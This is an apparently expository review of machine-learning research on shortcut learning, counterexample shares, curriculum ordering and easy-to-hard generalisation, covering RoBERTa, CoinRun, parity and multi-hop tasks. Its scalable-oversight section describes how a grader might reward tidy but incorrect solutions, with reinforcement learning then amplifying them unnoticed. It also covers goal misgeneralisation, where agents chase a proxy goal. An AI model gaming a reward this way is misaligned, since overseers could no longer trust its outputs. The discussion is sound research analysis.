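The same rule can be easy for one model and hard for another, depending on what each has already learned. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this by pretraining 12 RoBERTa models on between one million and one billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words.

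Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 20 tasks, each of which paired a linguistic rule with a surface rule. In one task, the linguistic rule was that the main verb ends in "-ing", and the surface rule was that the sentence contains "the". In every task, the two rules gave the same answer on the original training sentences. The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of these sentences with counterexamples that followed only the linguistic rule. The test sentences came from different templates, and the surface rule gave the wrong answer on every test sentence.

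| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule overtook the surface rule | Number among 10,000 training sentences |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 million | Transition incomplete at 1% | More than 100 |
| 10 million | 0.3% to 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 0.3% to 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Under way at 0% | 0 |

Individual tasks varied considerably around these overall patterns. Most models ignored sentence length even with no counterexamples, but showed a strong bias towards capitalisation. When the choice was between an irregular past-tense verb and title case, RoBERTa-base needed ten counterexamples, while the models trained on 100 million and one billion words needed 100.

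The models with less pretraining could usually learn the linguistic rule when no surface rule competed with it, but they didn't tend to use it when an easier rule also fitted. Warstadt and colleagues chose smaller networks for some of the smaller amounts of text to avoid overfitting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining data.

Later training can change these preferences too. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 on prompts whose worked examples fitted two rules. On two datasets of text pairs, the original version tended to rely on shallow features such as word overlap, while the version further trained to follow instructions tended to rely on meaning. The instruction training may have included similar tasks.

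Pretraining evidently helps models learn from the few counterexamples in ordinary data, but it doesn't make those counterexamples unnecessary. Tu and colleagues counted 727 in MNLI, only 0.19% of the dataset. After training on MNLI, a BERT model with no pretraining scored 50%, no better than chance, on HANS, the test built around word overlap. The pretrained BERT scored 63%, and the larger of two RoBERTa models scored 77%. Most of the pretrained models lost this advantage when trained without the high-overlap counterexamples.

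The kind of counterexample also matters. In about 85% of the 727 counterexamples, the second sentence reuses words from the first in a different arrangement. BERT scored 76% on the part of HANS that tests this pattern. It scored 53% where the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, and 59% where it is a complete grammatical unit within the first. These scores are consistent with BERT learning most about the pattern it had seen most often, but the patterns may also differ in difficulty.

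Tu and colleagues found even fewer counterexamples in QQP, a set of 364,000 question pairs where the task is to decide whether the two questions mean the same thing. One shortcut is to answer yes whenever both questions contain the same words, and only 247 pairs contradict it. The models trained on QQP all scored below 43% on PAWS, which tests this shortcut with pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped.

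Training BERT on QQP together with other sentence-pair datasets raised its PAWS score from 36% to 46%. To find out why, Tu and colleagues removed 228 counterexamples from QQP, and the score fell to 38%. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44%. So most of the gain depended on 0.06% of the QQP data, and the extra datasets helped mainly by letting BERT learn more from those few examples. But BERT still scored only 46%, so 247 counterexamples are far from enough when the intended distinction is subtle.

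### Moving the coin

A small share can also be enough in reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so moving right worked as well as looking for the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end. They could still avoid enemies and obstacles, so they had learned to play the game but not that the reward was for reaching the coin.

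They then trained a series of agents with the coin at a random location in some of the levels. Changing 2% of levels (about 2,000, if they used their standard 100,000) made agents miss the coin much less often, and changing more helped further.

An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it, so a raw success rate can be misleading. Langosco and colleagues allowed for this by measuring how often the agent would have touched an invisible coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, reports that an agent trained with the coin always at the end got it in 59% of levels where the coin had been moved. That was only 3.63% more than an agent that moved right and jumped at random, and the trained agent could have gained the difference by avoiding monsters and lava.

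Counterexamples don't have to cover every possible case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin at random within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner of a maze, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This may be because cheese near the corner barely contradicts the shortcut, since an agent that goes to the corner ends up close to the cheese anyway.

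### Number and share

A small share of counterexamples was enough when the intended rule was about as easy for the model as the shortcut. A coin is easy to see, a network can detect a 1 as easily as a 2, and a model trained on billions of words can readily identify the main verb. When the intended rule was much harder, as with matching the first and last numbers or comparing two nearly identical questions, the model needed far more evidence.

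The same percentage can also mean very different numbers of counterexamples. In the grammar tasks, 0.1% is two sentences for Lovering and colleagues and ten for Warstadt and colleagues, while for the number sequences it is 200 sequences. None of these experiments varied the training set's size while keeping the share of counterexamples fixed, so we can't tell from them whether the number or the share matters more.

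In the toy model with two weights, whether the share or the number of counterexamples matters most depends on how training length is set. If the number of updates is fixed, the share matters most, because cutting it from 10% to 1% makes the push towards the reasoning feature ten times weaker once the model has fitted the shortcut. If the number of passes through the data is fixed, the number of counterexamples matters most. Adding shortcut examples then lowers the share and weakens the push, but the larger dataset provides enough extra updates to make up for this, although the added examples also strengthen the shortcut.

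More training passes can't always make up for having few counterexamples, because a network may memorise them. But the toy model's limit of 100 counterexamples comes from the numbers chosen for that model, and a pretrained network can sometimes learn a general rule from only ten, as RoBERTa-base did.

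## When does a model need easy examples to learn hard reasoning?

A model needs easy examples when it can answer a hard problem correctly only by getting every part of the procedure right. In that case, learning one part doesn't lower the loss, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. Easy examples provide a direction because their answers depend on fewer parts. The clearest evidence comes from two artificial tasks, parity and function composition, where theorists can calculate how much each kind of example helps.

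### Parity

In a parity task, each input is a list of d numbers, called coordinates, and each coordinate is +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of them, and the learner doesn't know which k. If the label is the product of coordinates 1, 2 and 4, then the input (+1, −1, −1, −1, +1) has the label (+1)(−1)(−1) = +1.

Suppose each coordinate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is y = x₁x₂x₃. Flipping x₁ always flips the label, but x₁ alone doesn't help predict it. The correlation between them is the average of x₁y. Because x₁² = 1, x₁y equals x₂x₃, which averages zero. The correlation with y is also zero for an irrelevant coordinate and for a pair such as x₁x₂. Among products of coordinates, only x₁x₂x₃ is correlated with the label. If the label is instead the product of k = 5 coordinates out of 100, there are about 75 million possible sets of five, and a learner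 that has found four of the right coordinates predicts no better than one that has found none.

Parity is hard for learners that work from averages, but Gaussian elimination, a standard way to solve simultaneous equations, can find the relevant coordinates from roughly d examples. Theorists study learners that work from averages with the statistical-query model, in which a learner can query only averages over the data, each accurate to within some tolerance, and never sees single examples. The model is a common stand-in for gradient descent, which also relies on averages. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a lower bound of order d^k queries for parity. It also notes that revealing one relevant coordinate turns a parity of three into a parity of two, which takes far fewer examples to learn.

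Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, studied what happens when some of the inputs are easy. Their training mix is

D_mix = ρD_μ + (1 − ρ)D_u

A share ρ of the inputs is "sparse", meaning that most coordinates are +1. Each coordinate of a sparse input is −1 with probability (1 − μ)/2, which gives it an average of μ. The remaining inputs are uniform, with +1 and −1 equally likely. Sparse inputs are easy because multiplying by +1 changes nothing, so only the −1s can affect the product. Abbe and colleagues treat the number of −1s as the length of the example. When an input has a single −1, its label shows whether that coordinate is relevant.

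Sparse inputs also give each relevant coordinate a link to the label. For y = x₁x₂x₃, the averages on sparse inputs are:

relevant coordinate: E[x₁y] = E[x₂x₃] = μ²

irrelevant coordinate: E[x₄y] = E[x₁x₂x₃x₄] = μ⁴

For a parity of k coordinates, these become μ^(k−1) and μ^(k+1). A learner can use the gap between them to tell the two kinds of coordinate apart. Uniform inputs contribute nothing to the gap, so in a mix the gap is proportional to ρ. The random error in an average over n examples is about 1/√n, so detecting a gap of g takes about 1/g² examples. The table gives the figures for k = 3 and μ = 0.5.

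| Training inputs | Relevant coordinate | Irrelevant coordinate | Gap | Examples needed, roughly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse only | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 28 |
| Mix with 1% sparse | 0.0025 | 0.000625 | 0.001875 | 284,000 |
| Uniform only | 0 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

If only 1% of the inputs are sparse, the gap is 100 times smaller, so detecting it takes about 10,000 times as many examples. But a learner that first picks out the sparse inputs needs only about 2,800 examples from the mix, since about 28 of those will be sparse. The other 99% contain no information about single coordinates, so averaging over them only adds noise. Presenting the easy examples first can therefore help without adding data.

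### What Abbe and colleagues proved

In their main positive result, Abbe and colleagues train the first layer of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units on sparse inputs only, then train the second layer on the whole mix. They can identify the sparse inputs by counting the −1s, without knowing which coordinates are relevant. The network learns any parity of a fixed number of coordinates to accuracy 1 − ε in about d/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds when μ is a constant between 0 and 1 and ρ is at most of order 1/√d. The number of steps doesn't depend on ρ, but a smaller ρ requires more examples because sparse inputs are rarer.

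The proof uses a special loss that subtracts the average label, which is μ^k on sparse inputs. After the subtraction, an irrelevant coordinate's signal is μ^(k+1) − μ × μ^k = 0, while a relevant one keeps the full gap of μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1). The weights on relevant coordinates therefore grow while the others stay near zero. A second theorem covers a more common loss, but it requires very large batches and a learning rate that grows without limit.

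The negative result for training on the unsorted mix applies to fully connected networks of any depth with up to about d parameters, trained with any loss function, if their weights are initialised the same way for all coordinates. It also assumes batches of at least about 1/ρ² examples and a little random noise in each gradient. If ρ is at most about 1/d^(3+δ) for some δ > 0, the network's accuracy is still within about d^(−δ) of 50% after about d steps. Abbe and colleagues state this for k ≥ 6, although the general bound behind it seems to require k ≥ 6 + 2δ.

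Together, the two results show that ordered training can succeed where unordered training, given the same number of steps, does little better than guessing. However, the proof of failure applies only when easy examples are extremely rare. With 100 coordinates, ρ must be below about one in a million. The proof also relies on the noise, because there is no known way to prove such a lower bound for ordinary gradient descent without it.

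### How the share of easy examples changes the value of ordering

Abbe and colleagues also ran experiments with much larger shares of sparse inputs, from 0.01% to 50%. They used 100 coordinates, k = 5 and μ = 0.98, so a sparse input had one −1 on average. They trained the network's four hidden layers together. With the ordered method, they trained on sparse inputs until the loss was very low, then on the full training set.

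Ordering saved the most examples when 1% of the inputs were sparse. With much smaller shares, unordered training needed about a million examples, which was also enough with no sparse inputs. Ordered training took the same number of steps at every share, while unordered training took more as sparse inputs became rarer. Ordering was harmful when 50% of the inputs were sparse.

Easy examples therefore saved data and time here, but the network could also learn this parity from uniform inputs alone. They saved more as the number of relevant coordinates grew. Parities of more coordinates were harder to learn without ordering, but with ordering, 100,000 examples were enough to learn every parity that Abbe and colleagues tried. When they lowered μ to 0.02, which makes the "sparse" inputs almost uniform, ordering made no difference.

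The benefit didn't extend to every function. When the target was x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₆x₇x₈x₉x₁₀x₁₁, ordering helped the network learn the first product but not the second. When the target combined x₁x₂ with a product of six coordinates, ordering hardly helped. Abbe and colleagues conclude that their method mostly speeds up learning of the shortest product, so a more complex target might need several stages of increasing difficulty.

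In a parity experiment in *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), a transformer needed about a million samples without a curriculum and about 8,000 with one. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) extends the parity by one coordinate in each phase. The model stores the product of the first k coordinates in an extra token, so in the next phase it only has to multiply that token by one more coordinate. This worked substantially better than ordering the data without the extra token, so easy examples seem to help more when the model can reuse the results it learned from them.

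### Composing many steps

Parity has a simple structure that a shallow network can represent. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied a task closer to multi-step reasoning, called k-fold composition. The solver starts with one of N items and passes it through 2k lookup tables. Half of the tables are hidden. They stay the same in every problem, but the problem never shows them, so the model has to learn them. The other half are visible and change from problem to problem. Hidden and visible tables alternate:

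f(σ, x) = σ_k(π_k(… σ₁(π₁(x)) …))

Here x is the starting item, π₁ to π_k are the hidden tables and σ₁ to σ_k are the visible ones. Each table is a permutation, so it never sends two items to the same place. For example, with two folds and three items, suppose x = 1. The first hidden table sends 1 to 2, the first visible table sends 2 to 3, the second hidden table sends 3 to 1, and the second visible table sends 1 to 2, so the answer is 2. In an everyday equivalent, working out when a quarterback plays from the date of a football match requires knowing that quarterbacks play football.

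A short calculation shows why long problems give so little guidance. Suppose the learner has a fraction a of the entries right in each hidden table. If the visible tables are random, its accuracy exceeds that of guessing by

(1 − 1/N) × ((Na − 1)/(N − 1))^k

With five items and two correct entries in each table, the advantage is 20 percentage points on one-fold problems, 0.3 points on four-fold problems, and about 0.00000002 points on 16-fold problems. If even one hidden table is no better than random, the advantage is zero, however accurate the others are. As with parity, improving one part doesn't raise accuracy until the learner has improved all of them. One-fold problems avoid this because they test each hidden table separately.

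Wang, Nichani and colleagues prove that a statistical-query learner that sees only k-fold problems needs either N^(Ω(k)) queries or precision of that order, which is exponential in k. By the usual conversion from precision to data, it therefore needs exponentially much computation or exponentially many examples. In principle, about kN examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, contain enough information to identify the hidden tables, but that information is hard to extract from averages.

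Adding easier problems removes the exponential dependence on k. If k is a power of two, the training data can include problems with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to k folds. Wang, Nichani and colleagues prove that a transformer with log₂k + 1 layers can then learn the task from about k⁴N⁶ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling k multiplies this number by 16, whereas it would square a number such as N^k. The first layer learns the hidden tables from one-fold problems, and each later layer joins two stretches that the previous layer can solve. For example, an eight-fold problem is two four-fold problems, one after the other.

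The same guarantee holds when the training data include every problem length from the start. In Wang, Nichani and colleagues' analysis, a layer gets no useful gradient until the layer below has learned its part, so the layers learn in order even though the data are unordered. But the proofs describe a simplified transformer with some matrices fixed in advance and a separate output layer for each problem length, trained with a few very large gradient steps.

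A standard transformer with ordinary training learned four-fold problems from an even mix of 100,000 one-, two- and four-fold problems. Another model that trained only on four-fold problems failed to learn them.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that most lower bounds like these show that at least one function in a class is hard to learn, which reveals little about any particular function. Recent results for the product of all the coordinates are an exception. In a similar theorem for reinforcement learning, Ran-Milo and colleagues show that training without simple examples leaves the model almost unchanged for an exponentially long time.

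An easy example can also be the same problem with its intermediate steps written out. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a simplified transformer can learn parity from worked solutions and then keep solving it as they remove the written steps one at a time. They also found in experiments that a single mixture of long and short worked solutions may be enough, without gradual removal. However, in tasks that required tracking a changing state, accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs often fell as the written steps disappeared, and the models could learn shortcuts.

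### Questions with two, three and four steps

Yao and colleagues measured how quickly the need for data grows when a model has to answer without writing its reasoning. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on facts about 500 invented people, each with 20 relations to others, such as who Jennifer's instructor is. The models also trained on questions that combine these facts, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", and then had to answer new combinations. The table gives the smallest tested number of training questions that brought accuracy above 80%.

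| Steps | Possible questions | Questions needed, training on that length only | Questions of that length needed, with shorter ones first |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | – |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

The cause was the number of combinations, since each extra step multiplies the number of possible chains of relations by 20. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, the model learned four-step questions from 20,000 examples. So a four-step question isn't necessarily hard to learn if few of its steps vary. Pretrained and larger GPT-2 models showed the same kind of growth.

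The model needed fewer training questions when it started with shorter ones. It learned to answer four-step questions after training on 232,000 questions in total, including 32,000 two-step and 100,000 three-step questions. That total was about a ninth of the number it needed without the shorter ones. In the early stages, the model learned to look up the first person in the chain, and it then built on this by learning the later lookups.

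Mixing in the same shorter questions from the start helped only modestly, and the model still needed two million four-step questions. This seems to conflict with Wang, Nichani and colleagues' theorem for mixed data. One likely reason is that the theorem describes a transformer in which each layer has its own clear signal, whereas Yao and colleagues' models used the same output for every length and could also lower the loss by memorising questions.

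Ordering also changed how much practice the models had at each length. Both methods used 40,000 updates for four-step questions, but the ordered method spent the first 10,000 on two-step questions alone. With 100,000 four-step questions in each method, two-step questions make up about 14% of practice in the mixed method and 38% in the ordered one, if each stage draws its questions in proportion to their numbers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the order itself. A mix that repeated the short questions more often might do better than the one tested.

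### The ratio of composed to single facts

Easy examples can't teach a model to combine facts if it sees too few combinations. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on invented single facts, analogous to who Barack's wife is and when Michelle was born, and on invented two-step facts, analogous to when Barack's wife was born. They varied the ratio φ of two-step facts to single facts in the training set.

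With the ratio φ at 7.2, the model fitted the training data after about 14,000 updates, but its accuracy on new combinations was still below 10%. That accuracy became nearly perfect only after about 50 times as many updates, an example of grokking. With φ at 18, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Increasing the number of people and facts while keeping φ fixed made no such difference, so the ratio mattered more than the size of the training set.

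Wang, Yue and colleagues explain this by comparing how much the model has to store if it memorises every answer or learns to combine facts. If there are F single facts, memorising everything takes F + φF entries, or 19F when φ is 18. A model that looks up one fact and then another needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 2F, because different layers handle the two lookups. The higher φ is, the more storage the model saves by learning to combine facts. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours the solution that stores less.

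This also suggests another reading of Yao and colleagues' results. They added questions while keeping the people and facts the same, which raised the ratio of questions to single facts from about 2 to 200. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more questions from the effect of a higher ratio.

Wang, Yue and colleagues showed a model 5% of the single facts only on their own during training, never in combinations. The model learned these facts but couldn't combine them with each other, even after two million updates. The layers that perform the second lookup hadn't stored them, because no training example had required it. To use a fact in new combinations, this model had to see it used in other combinations during training.

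### Shorter commands and longer tests

Evidence from language tasks is more mixed. Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023), in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, trained small transformers on SCAN*, an enlarged version of a dataset of commands such as "walk twice" that a model translates into actions. They used the Jump test, in which the model has to use the word "jump" in combinations it didn't see in training.

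Accuracy on this test was 17% when the longest training example had a length of 500, and 47% when the maximum length was 62. Limiting each example to two different basic words, without reducing the vocabulary, raised accuracy to 49%. All the models trained for the same number of steps. Zhou and colleagues suggest that each word's role is easier to work out from a short command, much as a relevant coordinate is easier to identify from a sparse input.

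Longer training examples worked better in another experiment, where the test commands were up to twice as long as the longest one in training. Models trained on lengths up to 62 got about 15% right, while those trained on lengths up to 250 got more than 80%, even though their test commands were also longer. The best mix therefore depends on what makes the test hard, since short commands helped the models use a word in new combinations and long ones helped them handle length.

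Zhou and colleagues also compared subsets of three datasets of natural requests. Each subset contained a quarter of the training examples. They counted an example as easy if it was close to the centre of a group of similar sentences. This measure reflects how typical an example is, not how many steps it takes.

| Dataset | Easiest examples | Hardest examples | Half of each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ATIS | 40.9% | 52.3% | 48.1% |
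| SMCalFlow | 37.4% | 46.4% | 43.7% |
| SMCalFlow-CS, which tests new combinations | 36.7% | 38.4% | 39.4% |

The mixture was best only on the dataset that tests new combinations. Its one-point lead there is no larger than the standard deviation over three runs. The easiest examples were the worst choice on all three datasets, possibly because they covered too little of the variety in natural language.

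Starting with a small set of examples can even make a model less accurate. In one test on GeoQuery, a set of questions about geography, Zhou and colleagues trained first on 20% of the examples and gradually added the rest. This lowered accuracy from 42% to 25%. With a training set about 20 times as large, accuracy fell only from 48% to 45%. The first examples weren't chosen for being easy, but the result suggests that a curriculum needs enough different easy examples to keep the model from memorising them.

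### Why easy examples help where shortcut examples harm

A model learns quickly from both easy examples and shortcut examples, but only the easy examples teach it part of the solution to a hard problem. The relevant coordinates are the same in sparse and uniform inputs, so a network that finds them in sparse inputs can use them in uniform ones. A hidden table that a model learns from one-fold problems is one of the tables it needs for 16-fold problems. By contrast, learning to return the only date in a passage doesn't help a model choose the right date when a passage contains two.

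In the earlier toy model with two weights, a shortcut example contains a feature s that the model can use instead of the reasoning feature r, while an easy example has a higher a, which makes r more available. Suppose 10% of the examples have a = 1, the other 90% have a = 0.1, and none contain the shortcut. At the start, the easy examples push w_r with a strength of 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, slightly more than the 0.045 from all the others together. Because every example uses the same w_r, increasing it also raises the scores on the hard examples.

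Easy examples can also contain a shortcut. In the experiments by Abbe and colleagues, most coordinates of a sparse input were +1, so its label was usually +1 too. A network that always answered +1 would be right for (1 + 0.98⁵)/2, or about 95%, of the sparse inputs without learning anything about which coordinates matter. Abbe and colleagues avoided this by training on the sparse inputs until the loss was lower than a constant answer can achieve. The uniform inputs also act as counterexamples, because answering +1 is right for only half of them.

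## Can training on easy problems alone produce skill on hard ones?

Training on easy problems alone can improve a pretrained model's performance on hard ones, sometimes as much as training on hard problems does. Two papers argued this in 2024. Later experiments found that the benefit usually shrinks as the gap in difficulty grows, and that it depends on what the model could do beforehand.

The proofs about parity and function composition describe networks that start with no knowledge of the task, so they don't settle the question. A language model may have learned during pretraining to solve the hard problems and need only a few examples to start doing so.

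### The optimistic case in 2024

Hase and colleagues tested the same model on hard questions after it had seen no examples, easy examples or hard examples. They then calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

share of the gap closed = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. Suppose a model gets 40% right with no examples, 58% after easy examples and 60% after hard ones. The easy examples have closed 18 points of a 20-point gap, or 90%.

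In the main experiment, Llama-2-70b saw eight or ten examples in its prompt, which left its parameters unchanged.

| Test questions | Easy examples | Hard examples | Share of the gap closed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |
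| StrategyQA (trivia that combines facts) | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples give 70% to 100% of the benefit of hard ones, but most of these estimates are very uncertain. The interval for StrategyQA includes both no benefit from easy examples and a larger benefit than from hard ones. One reason for the uncertainty is that the gain from hard examples can be small. Over all the MMLU questions, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 56.8%, so an error of two points would change the estimated share by almost a quarter.

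They also gave Mixtral-8x7B, another open model, ten examples from third grade, eighth grade, high school or college. Its accuracy on college questions was between 52.8% and 55.3% whichever level the examples came from. The level mattered more for Llama-2-70b, for which eighth-grade examples closed 74% of the gap and third-grade examples closed 57%.

Easy data can even be the better choice if hard data cost more. Hase and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama-2-70b's internal representations, using 10 to 320 examples. They assumed that a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one, and supported this assumption by noting that their MMLU data contain about twice as many high-school questions as college ones. For the same budget, easy examples gave better results on hard questions more often than not.

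Training on easy data also did better than training on hard data when the hard data had more wrong labels. High error rates in hard data are plausible. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts correctly answer about 90% of MMLU questions, but at most 72% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems.

Hase and colleagues' explanation is that the examples draw out knowledge and skills from pretraining. The GSM8K scores support this. Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% of the problems when the prompt only asked it to think step by step, but 56.2% after it saw eight worked solutions. Eight solutions can't teach much arithmetic, so the model probably knew most of it already. The examples also show the model how to set out an answer, but they seem to do more than that. When the researchers used trivially simple questions in the same format, accuracy on hard questions still varied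 with the difficulty of the examples.

The small number of examples also limits what the comparison can show. If ten easy examples can't teach a new procedure, ten hard ones probably can't either, so both will give similar scores. Even when Hase and colleagues updated the model's parameters, they used only 160 examples.

### A grader trained on easy problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used much larger training sets and a different approach. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than writing one, so skill at judging might carry over better to hard problems. They used MATH, a set of competition problems in five difficulty levels, and treated levels 1–3 as easy and 4–5 as hard. They trained one model to write solutions and another to grade them, both using only easy problems. The best grader in their first set of experiments judged both the steps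 and the final answer.

The grader can help without further training of the first model. The first model writes many solutions to a problem, and the grader's score for each solution counts as a weighted vote for its answer. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and two give 15, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6. A simple majority would choose 12, but the weighted vote chooses 15 by 1.3 to 0.4.

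With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, a model with 34 billion parameters reached 52.5% on 500 test problems from all five levels. Simple majority voting over 256 solutions gave at most 46.0% for models of this size trained on easy problems. The larger number of solutions may explain some of that difference, but weighted voting also beat simple voting when the numbers of solutions were equal, and its advantage was larger on hard problems.

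Sun and colleagues also used a grader of individual steps to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. The model was trained on problems from every level, but with correct answers only for the easy ones. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote one solution per problem.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All levels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning on levels 1–5 | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
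| Supervised fine-tuning on levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the grader | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning came on easy problems. The percentages imply that 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, and that the model solved 39 of these before reinforcement learning and 42 after. With a different set of training solutions, the number rose from 32 to 39. The strongest evidence that the grader helps with hard problems therefore comes from voting.

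The first two rows extend the finding of Hase and colleagues beyond a handful of examples. Leaving out the hard problems lowered the score on easy test problems but not on hard ones. However, both models solved so few hard problems that a modest benefit from hard training data would be difficult to detect.

A grader also helped with programming. Sun and colleagues trained a grader and Code Llama, a model for writing programs, on introductory tasks. The 34-billion-parameter version solved 6.0% of interview-level tasks when it wrote one program per task, and 10.7% when it wrote 16 and the grader chose one. On the 100 competition tasks, it solved one with the first method and three with the second.

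### Supervising work that people cannot check

Both papers address scalable oversight, the AI safety problem of how to train a model on tasks whose results people can't reliably judge. An unsolved mathematics problem has no answer key, and even experts may miss an error in a long proof. If skill carries over from easy problems, people only have to provide correct answers to problems they can check. If a grader's judgement also carries over, the grader can reward good work on the problems that people can't check.

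Neither paper tests whether training on easy problems helps with hard problems whose answers are unknown, because the researchers needed known answers to measure accuracy. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions, such as unsolved scientific ones, for which almost no amount of human effort can produce reliable labels.

The grader can learn a shortcut as well. If most tidy solutions to easy problems are correct, it might give tidy solutions high scores, and nobody could catch this mistake on hard problems. Reinforcement learning would then make the first model better at writing tidy solutions, whether or not they were correct. Sun and colleagues suspect something similar happened in their voting experiments, where choosing the single solution with the highest score worked less well than the weighted vote. Choosing this way may have favoured solutions that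 the grader had mistakenly scored too high.

### How the benefit changes with distance

Kordi and colleagues tested smaller differences in difficulty. They fine-tuned a model on one of the ten difficulty groups in a dataset, tested it on the other nine, and compared each score with the model's score before fine-tuning. They also checked their difficulty ranking on Qwen3 models, which they had not used to create it, and found that accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest.

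The benefit was largest when the training and test groups were close in difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, training Qwen2.5-14B on the easiest group helped with other easy questions, but the gains quickly faded in the harder half. Some models trained on easy questions did worse on much harder ones than they had before training, and the reverse also happened. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easy ones.

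These results conflict with those of Hase and colleagues less than they seem to. On ARC, hardly any training group changed the score on any test group. If training on hard data brings no gain, the share of that gain that easy data provide is meaningless. The models had also been trained to follow instructions beforehand, which may have drawn out many of the skills that Llama-2-70b showed only after it saw examples. Hase and colleagues also found that third-grade questions had a weaker effect.

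Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to human measures of difficulty, but Hase and colleagues got similar results with their loss-based measure, which also comes from models.

Ranking questions by how often models fail may have contributed to the pattern. In a multiple-choice question that nearly every model gets wrong, a wrong option probably looks more convincing than the right one. Training on hundreds of such questions could teach a model to avoid the most convincing option. This shortcut would help on other hard questions and hurt on easy ones, similar to the BBH results. The hardest group may also contain questions with wrong answer keys. Kordi and colleagues did not test these possibilities.

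Results from reinforcement learning experiments also conflict. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a small model trained on levels 1–3 of MATH beat one trained on all five levels, even on level-4 problems, by 29.0% to 24.9%. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports that training improved a model's score on a competition test only when it used the hardest problems, but the gain was one question out of 15.

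### More steps of the same kind

Natural questions can be hard for many reasons, so it helps to study problems that differ only in their number of steps. Mordig and colleagues tested whether presenting easier problems first works better than random order. Every training set excluded the harder problems, so their experiment also tests easy-to-hard generalisation.

They used three tasks. The first was the chain of facts about coins, with at most five steps in training. The second was adding up quantities, with two to ten in training and 11 to 19 in testing. The third was a logic puzzle about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ben says "Ann and I are both knights" and Ann says "Ben is a knave". If Ben were a knight, his statement would make Ann a knight too, but then her statement would make him a knave. So Ben is a knave, which makes Ann's statement true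 and Ann a knight. Training puzzles had three to six characters and test puzzles had seven to ten, so the number of possible combinations of roles rose from at most 64 to as many as 1,024.

The table shows some results for two Llama 3.2 models trained by reinforcement learning. All the test problems are longer than those in training.

| Task | Model parameters | Test problems | Before training | Random order | Easier first |
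|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain of facts | 1 billion | 6 steps | 16% | 87% | 86% |
| Chain of facts | 1 billion | 10 steps | 5% | 60% | 63% |
| Chain of facts | 1 billion | 11–18 steps | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Chain of facts | 3 billion | 11–18 steps | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Adding quantities | 1 billion | 11 quantities | 2% | 93% | 88% |
| Adding quantities | 1 billion | 16–19 quantities | 0% | 53% | 52% |

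The order of the problems made no consistent difference in any of the three tasks, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. Mordig and colleagues also tried presenting harder problems first, with similar results. They compared only final accuracy after a fixed amount of training, so a curriculum might still make learning faster.

This differs from the results of Abbe et al. and Yao et al., whose models learned more efficiently when trained on easy examples first. Those models were trained from scratch and had to answer without writing out their reasoning. By contrast, the small Llama model already solved 95% of one-step problems in the chain-of-facts task, so it had little to learn from an easy first stage.

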